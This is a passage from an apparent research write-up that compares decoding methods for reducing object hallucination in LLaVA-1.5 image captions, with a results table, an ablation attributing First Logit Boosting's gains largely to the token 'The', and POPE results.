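| Greedy | 7.1% | 50.5% | 32.4% |
| VCD | 8.2% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| ICD | 6.4% | 51.0% | 30.6% |
| M3ID | 7.0% | 55.8% | 37.5% |
| First Logit Boosting | 4.9% | 48.8% | 25.2% |

VCD again does worse than plain greedy decoding. M3ID mentions five percentage points more of the real objects with the same share of false mentions, so it is better than it looks from its hallucination rate alone. First Logit Boosting has the fewest hallucinations but also omits more of the real objects.

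Most of its improvement seems to have little to do with stored visual evidence. Captions usually begin with "The", so the first logits strongly favour that word. Adding them back makes later sentences more likely to start with it too. With sampling, the share of sentences beginning with "The" rose from 67% to 89%.

An ablation, again with sampling, separated the two effects. Reusing only the logits of nouns lowered the share of false mentions from 11.9% to 9.2%. Reusing only the logit of "The" lowered it to 6.5%, close to the full method's 5.7%. Part of the gain from the nouns may come from the cutoff, which the baseline lacked.

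"The" probably helps because it tends to refer back to something already mentioned, whereas "a" introduces something new. In LLaVA-1.5's ordinary captions, a hallucinated object followed "a" 10.5% of the time and "the" 2.0% of the time. The method therefore seems to reduce hallucination largely by steering the model towards objects it has already named, which would also explain why greedy captions cover fewer real objects.

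On POPE, where the answer is usually the first token, the method had no effect beyond that of the plausibility cutoff. Sampling with only the cutoff gave identical accuracy on all three versions of the test.
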